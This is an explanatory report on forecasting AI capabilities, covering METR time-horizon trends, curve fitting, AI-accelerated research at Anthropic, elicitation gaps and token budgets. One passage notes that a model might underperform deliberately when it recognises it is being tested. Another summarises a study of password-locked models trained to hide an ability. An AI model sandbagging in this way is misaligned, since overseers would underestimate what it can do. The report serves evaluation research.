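| Doubling time | Doublings in 13 months | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
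|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.86 | 18 hours |
| 4 months | 3.25 | 48 hours |
| 3.6 months | 3.61 | 61 hours |

METR originally estimated that AI systems' time horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that growth may have sped up to a doubling every four months in 2024. After METR revised its task suite in January 2026, some readers took its figures to show tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

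Estimates of the doubling time for a single year depend on a few models, and analysts disagree about them. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024, which is six months rather than four, and at about 135 days in 2025. A doubling time of 135 days gives a forecast horizon of 38 hours at the end of 2026. Greenblatt had earlier thought there were fairly good arguments that progress would be much faster in 2025, with a horizon of perhaps eight hours by August, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the trend had been a better guide than those arguments.

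In mid-January 2026, Cotra extrapolated the long-run trend to a little under 20 hours for the end of the year. She raised that to a median of 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Starting from 5 hours, the median corresponds to a doubling time of 5.7 months, the 20th percentile to 8.2 and the 80th to 4.3, so the four-month trend was already outside her central range. A year earlier, she had erred in the other direction, overestimating nearly every benchmark score she forecast for the end of 2025.

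Three weeks after her forecast, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The 12-hour estimate implies a doubling time of two months, but the interval also includes the 6.3, 7.6 and 7.9 hours that the three doubling times in the table predict for the release date. A forecaster therefore could not use this measurement to determine which doubling time was right.

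Cotra changed her mind anyway, mostly because of results on individual tasks. The suite had 19 software tasks estimated at more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months, though these came with unusually precise specifications. In March she wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. Reaching that from 5 hours requires a doubling time of three months or less. The change of tasks in November will account for part of any difference between her January forecast and METR's final figure.

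### Six methods and 38 models

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of extending a trend to find out which works best. Two use an S-curve to predict a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. The other four first use a straight line to predict general ability from compute or date, then an S-curve to convert ability into a score. They measured ability either by the main factor common to a model's benchmark scores or by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick which of two models' answers they prefer.

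The backtest sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. It fitted each method to the oldest group to predict the second, then to the two oldest to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (root mean square), in percentage points, on six benchmarks for models that set a new record when they were released.

| Measure of ability in between | Starting from compute | Starting from date |
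|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Common factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods both start from the date, although in a separate test on all the models, not only the record-setters, date was the worst predictor of scores and compute did clearly better. Date alone is a poor guide across all models because small, weak ones come out every month. It is a better guide to record-setters because their developers have usually used about as much compute and as many new methods as the date allows. However, there are few record-setters, and some of the test periods were only two months long, so the backtest gives little idea of how well the methods work over a year or more.

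For their actual forecasts, the team predicted Elo ratings from dates and then benchmark scores from Elo ratings, because nearly every leading model had an Elo rating. They made a low-elicitation forecast, for models in a simple scaffold with no special tuning, and a high-elicitation forecast that included the best public results. For January 2026, they predicted scores of 54% (low) and 87% (high) on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairing real software, and 55% and 66% on Cybench, a set of 40 security exercises. They made only a low-elicitation forecast, 0.73, for RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems on which a strong expert solution scores 1.

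The best agents had reached these scores by about the turn of the year:

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best agents | 87% | about 81% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Cybench, best agents | 66% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.5, 32 of 39 tasks) |
| RE-Bench, low elicitation | 0.73 | above 1 (best agents) |

The SWE-bench forecast was about six points too high and the Cybench forecast 16 points too low. The forecast curves reached 81% on SWE-bench in early autumn 2025 and 82% on Cybench in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reached the first score roughly two months later than forecast and the second about seven months earlier. Pimpale and colleagues had noted that few people had tried hard to get good results on Cybench, which would explain why its past scores were a poor guide to what agents could do. They had also warned that the forecasts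 might be too cautious because their data came almost entirely from models made before reasoning training.

The RE-Bench forecast was for agents with little tuning, but the result comes from the best agents, so the comparison is unfair to the forecast. Still, the team's central estimate for reaching a score of 1 was December 2026, and agents passed that score about a year earlier. The 95% interval, August 2025 to May 2033, contained the actual date but was too wide to be much help in planning. The 54% and 55% forecasts apply to Apollo's own simple scaffold, so scores from other scaffolds don't test them.

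Some bolder forecasts of SWE-bench scores had already proved too high. The scenario *AI 2027*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85% by the end of that August. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the best score was still 75%, and another took GPT-5's short 80% horizon as strong evidence against the scenario's accelerating curve.

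### When the slope changes

The worst errors in trend extrapolation come from a change of slope. Epoch AI fitted one line to the models that set records on its capability index, the ECI, before reasoning training became standard, and another to the record-setting reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024. The older line rises by 6 points a year and the newer one by 14. In February 2025, a forecaster extending the older line to 9 June 2026 would have predicted an ECI score of 144. Claude Fable 5, released that day, scored 162. Those scores correspond to about 41% and 97% on ARC-AGI, the puzzle benchmark.

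The newer line reaches 170 at the end of 2026, with a 90% range of 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model. Cotra's January forecast for the ECI was 169. Epoch AI used data from 1 September, when no model had beaten Claude Fable 5 in the twelve weeks since its release. Claude Opus 5 came closest, with 161.6 in July, two points below the line and inside the range. A pause that long is weak evidence of a slowdown, since the two longest gaps between records in the series were 14 and 15 weeks, both at the start of the fast period.

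A line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, so it is easy to see a break in a series that has none. For its April 2026 report, Epoch AI therefore judged curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. It tried eight curves on each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. The slowest curve was a single straight line. Others bent once, curved gently upward or grew exponentially, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

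Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the first three measures. A single straight line did worse, which is good evidence that progress sped up. But several of the upward curves did about as well as the two lines, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate. The choice among them matters little for a forecast six months ahead but a great deal for one two years ahead, because progress is still accelerating on some of these curves and has settled at a new constant rate on others.

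The result also doesn't show that AI progress has accelerated in general, because the three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. WeirdML, the exception, has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a break in its trend would be hard to detect.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects to all such claims because capability has no natural unit. The pace of progress can change even when the doubling time is constant. On Nguyen and Fithian's bent curve, horizons could grow from 2 to 30 minutes with little gain in ability. If the doubling time had stayed the same after that, ability would have been growing faster.

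### A curve that levels off

None of Epoch AI's eight curves flattens toward a ceiling. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that an S-curve, which does flatten, fits METR's data as well as steady doubling does. They used the 15 models that had set records up to November 2025 and fitted the curve to the horizons themselves, not to their logarithms. The fitted curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025.

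The S-curve fits the data more closely, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But it has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues measured both errors on the data used for fitting. Their measure also gives most of the weight to the newest models. A ten-minute miss counts the same for GPT-2, which could only do tasks of a few seconds, as for GPT-5, so the early years hardly affect the result.

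An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The best horizons were 1 hour 32 minutes in April 2025 and 1 hour 50 minutes in July, which puts the ceiling somewhat above three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, the date printed on the preprint. METR's larger task suite had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives about five hours, which is still just below the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, so the simple S-curve was wrong within months.

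Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, in which the horizon is a product:

horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve. The paper proves that a product of several S-curves with staggered starts keeps growing rapidly until the last one bends, and then levels off. On this view, the long run of doublings came from new technologies taking over as earlier ones levelled off. The fitted curve for base ability bends in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then falls below it.

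So the test of the second model began only in the summer of 2026, when the best AI systems had already passed the range that METR's suite could measure reliably. Other evidence goes against the second model. The loss of OpenAI's pretrained models began to fall much faster in early 2026, which is hard to reconcile with base ability levelling off since 2024. In the title of their November update, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities relevant to AI research as "improving rapidly", and METR's capability index, the MCI, shows no break in 2026.

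That shows that no plateau had appeared by November, but it doesn't rule out a later one. Ge and colleagues said they meant to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and that continued exponential growth was also plausible. They are still right that if growth has depended on a new technique arriving whenever an old one was used up, a forecaster who extends the trend is assuming that another will arrive, and past horizons contain no information about what it will be.

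### Running out of hard tasks

The title of METR's November update also includes the claim that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A benchmark is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of its tasks. Scores then stop rising even if the models keep improving, so a trend line fitted to those scores will show a slowdown caused by the test.

A time horizon has no upper limit, so the estimate keeps rising as a benchmark saturates, but it becomes less precise. If a model passes 14 of 19 long tasks, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%, which helps explain why the interval around Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon is so wide.

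The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but they are expensive to make, and Cotra doubts that "time horizon" keeps its meaning for tasks that take weeks. One person debugging a failed test for an hour can't usefully share the work with three others. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and a project that takes several person-years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If long projects are bundles of shorter ones, then agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing it. The horizon would then rise sharply, at a time that couldn't have been predicted from the earlier doublings.

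Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely. Even well-organised projects benefit from people who understand the whole, and dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers can do without that understanding might itself take two months. A colleague of hers has proposed measuring how long a large team would need for a task, which would better indicate how much of the work has to happen in sequence. But forecasting in team time would require new human measurements, and there is no long record to extrapolate from.

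### When AI speeds up AI research

People and their computers produced the trend up to about 2025. If AI systems now do part of the research, each improvement can bring the next one closer, and the doubling time shrinks. Suppose a doubling takes four months and each one shortens the next by 10%. The first two doublings then take 7.6 months instead of 8, a difference too small to detect with intervals as wide as METR's, but five take 16.4 months instead of 20, and ten take 26 instead of 40. If the pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months, so at some point a shortage of chips, slow experiments or harder problems must break it.

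Measuring how much AI contributes is difficult even from inside a company. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to Benzinga (2026), the company wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast. It had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were beginning to saturate.

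METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's conclusion that Anthropic had probably been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The best public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

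*Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) reported the estimate of 1.9 as Anthropic developing its systems twice as quickly as a year ago. The estimate covers only scores on well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to wider abilities uncertain. With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also sped up later than OpenAI in the reasoning era, so some of the 1.9 could be Anthropic catching up.

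A forecast from this figure depends on what caused the acceleration, since a catch-up ends but a contribution from AI can grow. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The 80% is therefore closer to an expert's opinion than to a measurement, although these experts had seen far more than anyone else outside the company.

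The AI Futures Project rebuilt its forecasts around these numbers within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Taking 80% of a doubling gives about the same figure, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. They stress that this is a much larger effect than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive, and they put it five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which commenters had thought refuted in August 2025. Less than three months before the update, even the most aggressive version of their model, Daniel Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of a factor of 1.7 or more by November below 4%.

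Their forecasts concern the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Now all of them expect it in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development down. They reached that date in several ways:

| Method | Predicted date |
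|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's chart of how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Keeping only runs of their model that reach a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The dates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change, and the first and last rows both rely on it. The last row also depends on assumptions about the recent past. When Lifland and colleagues added the requirement that the factor had been 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later because the remaining runs were growing more slowly. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

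METR's range includes overall speed-ups of both 1.3 and 3. If AI's share is still 80%, it contributes a factor of about 1.2 in the first case and 2.4 in the second. A factor of 1.2 would not have been very surprising under the old model, and it would remove most of the case for moving the forecasts to 2027. If the factor is 2.4, even the February date might be too late.

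## Correcting for abilities that testing did not bring out

Forecasters fit their trends to test scores, which may fall well short of what a model can do. Elicitation means getting a trained model to show its abilities, for example by rewriting its prompt, giving it better tools or training it a little further. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test score and the score it could reach with better elicitation.

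The gap lowers the scores behind the trend, and it widens after release as users find better methods. Suppose testers have always scored models 0.5 too low in log-odds. The fitted line then has the right slope but is too low everywhere, so a forecast of 50% should be 62%. If the gap also grows by 0.2 a year, the slope is too shallow, and the error increases with every year of extrapolation. Pimpale and colleagues made separate low- and high-elicitation forecasts for this reason.

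Scores from academic papers need particular care. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models tested in 12,668 papers with the best model publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind on the ECI, or about nine months at the recent pace of 14 points a year. In the 746 papers that give test dates, the median lag was only 3.5 points. Either the estimated dates for the other papers exaggerate the lag, or researchers who report dates also use newer models. Only 21% of the full-text articles on reasoning models said whether reasoning was switched on.

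### Where the gap comes from

Even the layout of a prompt can change a score. Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests AI models, cites a 2023 experiment in which formatting alone changed the accuracy of some openly available models by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic reported differences of about 5 points from edits as small as changing an answer option's label from (A) to (1).

The scaffold and its tools can matter as much as the choice between leading models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, collected cases in which only the scaffold changed. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing software, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. That 9.5-point difference is nearly twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in the standard scaffold. They argue that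 the scaffold often determines more of the result than the model does. However, the six models came from the top of a ranking, so their scores were bound to be close. Models released over several years differ much more.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, found no link between a scaffold's complexity and its results. It reports that GPT-4o repaired 23.2% of a set of software faults in one scaffold and 38.8% in another. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was narrower, from 73.2% to 77.6%.

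Some of these differences are noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a change of scaffold lowered GPT-4o's score on 15 retail tasks from 0.667 to 0.400, a loss of four tasks. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a gain of two tasks, when it was rerun with nothing changed. The effect of the scaffold also varies by benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently models ranked across scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Consistency was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web, although the second figure could be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.58.

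Fine-tuning, which is further training on a modest amount of data, can add more than a scaffold does. METR (2024) measured both on 195 fairly easy tasks, including programming exercises, server repairs and estimation questions. In a simple scaffold that could run code, the raw pretrained GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks. The post-trained version that OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30% in the same scaffold. METR then added tools, reworked the prompts, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight actions at every step. The score rose from 30% to 38%, but each figure had a margin of error of six points and the gain was not statistically significant. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and one based on LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's simple one.

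METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect of OpenAI's post-training. METR could also fine-tune GPT-4 only through a restricted interface, and full access might have produced a gain of more than eight points. The experiment is good evidence that tests of a raw pretrained model are a poor guide to what the finished product can do, but much weaker evidence that further improvements after a company's post-training will be small.

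Refusals are a simpler problem. A model that declines to attempt a dangerous task scores zero, as does a model that cannot do it, but a small amount of fine-tuning usually removes the refusal. METR (2024) therefore advises testers to treat refusals as faults in the test. A model could also underperform deliberately, either because someone trained it to or because it recognises that it is being tested and has a goal that a low score would serve.

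### Compute-equivalent gain

Five points from a scaffold on one benchmark and ten points from a web browser on another are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert both into a compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise the score by the same amount. The calculation has four steps:

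1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure its score with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Suppose ten times the training compute adds 8 points to a benchmark score, and a scaffold adds 5. If the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the scaffold raises the score as much as multiplying compute by 10^(5/8), or about 4.2. This result depends heavily on the 8-point estimate. If tenfold compute adds 6 points instead, the scaffold is equivalent to about 6.8 times the compute, and if it adds 12, about 2.6 times.

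Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and most of their figures are lower bounds taken from other papers. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. The tools therefore improved results on those tests more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

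| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | unchanged |
| Asking the model to think step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold (LATS) | over 10 on short programming problems | about 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |
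| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | unchanged |

Some of these enhancements needed fine-tuning, which typically took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. As the last row shows, a compute-equivalent gain is not a general increase in ability, because most enhancements help with particular kinds of task, while more pretraining helps with almost everything.

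*Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* proposes using these figures to forecast how much a model will improve after training, but says it contains a lot of guesswork. The gains may also overlap, since a model that already checks its work carefully benefits less from a scaffold that prompts it to do so. And companies now build many of the techniques in the table into their products. If a forecaster's data come from models that already reason step by step and use tools, adding those gains would count them twice.

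### Repeated attempts and the logarithmic axis

If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a system has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. A user benefits only if they can recognise the correct answer, for example with a program's tests or a proof checker.

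The formula applies to a single problem and can be badly misleading when used with a benchmark average. A model that scores 10% on average might have a 10% chance of solving each problem. Or it might always solve the same tenth of the problems and never the rest, so its score after ten attempts would still be 10%. Real results are often closer to the second case, as Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data.

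Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) warns about the charts companies use to show how scores rise with inference compute. These charts often put compute on a logarithmic axis, so a straight rising line looks like steady progress even though each equal gain in score takes several times as much compute as the one before. Running an unimproved model repeatedly and keeping its best answer gives a similar line between scores of about 20% and 80%. Ord guessed that OpenAI's o1 did better than this kind of brute force, but the published chart could not show it.

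Ord's main example is OpenAI's first result for o3 on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. The score rose from 32% for o1 to 88% for o3 within a few months. But the best o3 run cost about $3,000 per puzzle and used over 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest o1 run, and OpenAI had also fine-tuned o3 for the benchmark. The two models' compute ranges did not overlap, so their scores could not be compared at equal cost. Ord assumed that costs fall by a factor of about four each year. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction takes five years, since 4^5 is 1,024.

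Whether the 88% belongs in a trend depends on what the forecaster wants to know. The figure would mislead a forecaster asking what ordinary customers will soon be able to do, but one worried about a well-funded attacker should include it, because such an attacker might pay $3,000 for one success.

### What larger token budgets added in 2026

When METR tested agents built on GPT-4, their scores levelled off before the limit of 500,000 tokens per task. Newer models can make use of far more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave recent models up to 50 million tokens on a set of hacking exercises. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of the tasks were solved only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success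 rate. The average run at the highest limit cost about $10, so the earlier, smaller limits had hidden abilities that were cheap to reveal. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, also from AISI, reports the same pattern, with no plateau, for seven models on longer simulated attacks.

A cap on tokens also distorts time horizons, because longer tasks need more tokens and so are cut off first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the tokens required grow roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs five to ten times as many. At the frontier, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated 80% horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14.

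The trend for models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget. AISI had earlier estimated, using a budget of 2.5 million tokens, that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper would double them every 2.9 months. The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change, because the longest task in AISI's suite takes a person 12 hours and the estimate extends the fitted curve past that point.

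McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, checked whether this holds outside hacking. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same simple scaffold, which summarised earlier work whenever the model's context filled up, and let each model submit up to 999 answers per run. Each model ran ten times on each task, and in five of those runs they told it after each submission whether its answer was right. The table shows the average gain when the budget rose from the highest that other testers commonly used to the highest in the experiment.

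| Benchmark | Increase in tokens | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |

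The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the starting budgets were already large. According to AISI's summary, performance on them rose about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench started from a tiny budget and still gained almost nothing. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, such as by running code. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and the gain varied between models by about as much as the average gain.

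The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any submission was correct, even if the model had not been told which one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25 points with feedback and 9 without it. A user who cannot tell which submission is correct should expect a gain of less than 9 points.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger token budget barely improved one model's score (Model E's) even on the hacking tasks in Cybench. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A forecaster who works out how much a small budget lowered one model's score, and applies the same correction to its successor, will therefore often correct too little.

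### Recovering an ability that researchers hid

Testers rarely know what a model could do at its best, so they cannot tell how far its test score falls short. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues solved this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They trained a model to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability without the password and compared the result with the model's score when given the password. In the programming experiment, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. The other main tasks were mathematics, finding faults in code, and the multiple-choice test MMLU.

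Fine-tuning on good example answers recovered most of the hidden performance, often with a single example on tasks with long answers and with a few hundred on MMLU. Training on examples from one subject usually restored performance in the others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with its own password. When the examples came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model ended up better than Llama but often well below its own full ability, however many examples it received.

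The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model got no examples, only feedback on whether each of its answers was right. This recovered most of the ability in programming and in finding faults. It worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that gave hardly any correct answers to reinforce.

These experiments probably make elicitation look easier than it is. The researchers had trained the models to do the tasks well shortly before hiding the ability, which may have made it easier to recover. In a toy version, small models that had learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Nobody had tried to make the locks resist fine-tuning. The weak-example result matters most for forecasting because nobody can write good examples for a model that outperforms every person. Testers then have to use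 reinforcement learning or examples that are worse than the model's best work.

### Estimating what remains

A forecaster needs to decide whose results to predict, since a company with a large budget will get more out of a model than a student will. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* varies elicitation to represent attackers with different skills, expertise and computing power. It also recommends establishing a baseline, running a pilot, keeping tuning tasks separate from test tasks, and reporting both failed and successful methods.

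After the pilot, testers following METR's guidelines improve the prompts, tools and training on a set of development tasks. They then run the model on separate test tasks and read the failures before settling the final score. If a bug cut off the instructions, or the model submitted an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused, they fix the fault and rerun the task, or count it as a success. If the model misunderstood a difficult concept, they count the task as a failure. Some fixes help on some tasks but hurt on others. For example, telling the model to check every step can use up its budget. When a failure needs this kind of fix, testers may either correct it in the test or make a reasonable attempt on the development tasks and accept the failures that remain. In 2024, METR called the scheme a set of informed guesses that it had not yet tried in full.

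Several signs suggest that the elicitation was inadequate:

- The model fails easy tasks, ignores its tools or follows instructions less reliably than its predecessor.
- Results on the same task vary wildly from run to run.
- The latest changes to the prompt or scaffold were still raising the score when testing stopped.
- Many runs ended because the budget ran out.

Runs that hit a token limit should be repeated without it before anyone draws a conclusion. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents could turn their skills into cheap reusable tools, and 21 of its 60 runs hit the limit of 5 million tokens. When the researchers repeated those runs without the limit, some agents did substantially better, but most still fell short for other reasons.

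The effect of a larger budget is the easiest part of the gap to estimate. McFadyen and colleagues calculate the slope at the end of the curve from the score at the full budget and the score at half of it:

slope = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

Suppose a model scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million. The slope is 3 / log₁₀ 2, or about 10 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. If the trend continues, going from 10 million to 50 million tokens would add about 7 points, since log₁₀ 5 is about 0.7, and bring the score to about 50%. McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope below one point as a sign that the curve has nearly levelled off. Extrapolating more than a few doublings is risky because the curve must flatten eventually, so one run with a large token budget on a sample of tasks is a useful check.

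AISI and the security company Irregular suggest choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success, but this can miss some of what a model can do. In a hypothetical example, 100 runs at $10 each produce 30 successes, at $33 per success, while 100 runs at $40 each produce 35, at $114 per success. Choosing the $10 budget would miss five tasks that the model can do.

The record of earlier models is the best guide to how much untried methods could add. The forecaster can compare each model's score at release with the best score anyone got from it on the same tasks a year later. If better scaffolds and prompts typically added 0 to 8 points, the forecast for the model above becomes 50% to 58%. METR recommends that a second team try to beat the first team's score, and that testers later check their projections against the model's actual performance.

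Adding those corrected scores to a trend of uncorrected ones would make better testing look like faster progress. It is safer to extrapolate a series that uses the same tools and token budget for every model, then add the estimated gap to the result. Too much tuning causes the opposite error. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, warns that elicitation can overfit, which makes a model look more capable than it is. The usual sign is a much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks.

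### Why no test gives an upper bound

A model that completes a task without cheating or remembering the answer is able to do it, but a failure shows only that one combination of prompt, tools, budget and training did not work. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because a prompt nobody has found might bring it out. Fine-tuning covers more possibilities than prompting, but it can fail when there are too few good examples to train on or when the model makes no correct attempts to reinforce.

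Testers can make a narrower claim, for example that a skilled team with full access to the model, two months and 50 million tokens per attempt could not get above 43%. That claim is useful if the model's users will have similar resources, and a developer can add a safety margin in case they have more. The claim still cannot cover methods that nobody has invented. For example, asking a model to think step by step needs no further training, so finished models could have reached the higher scores this method produces before anyone thought of trying it.

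## Asking experts and forecasters

People who build or study AI systems know things that trend lines don't show, such as which training methods look promising and which benchmarks companies are working on. Surveys, forecasting panels and prediction markets are meant to turn that knowledge into numbers. Many forecasts made since 2022 can now be checked, and most of those about benchmarks were too low.

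### Who answers, and how the answers become one number

The largest surveys are of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports one that the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. The 2,778 respondents had all published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. Most of them estimated when AI would be able to do each of four tasks from a list of 39, so each task got about 250 estimates. For each task they gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2070. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

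Other surveys report the median answer, which can be very different from the average. If three people give an event probabilities of 2%, 5% and 80%, the average is 29% and the median is 5%. A few people with extreme answers can move the average a long way, but the median doesn't depend on how extreme those answers are.

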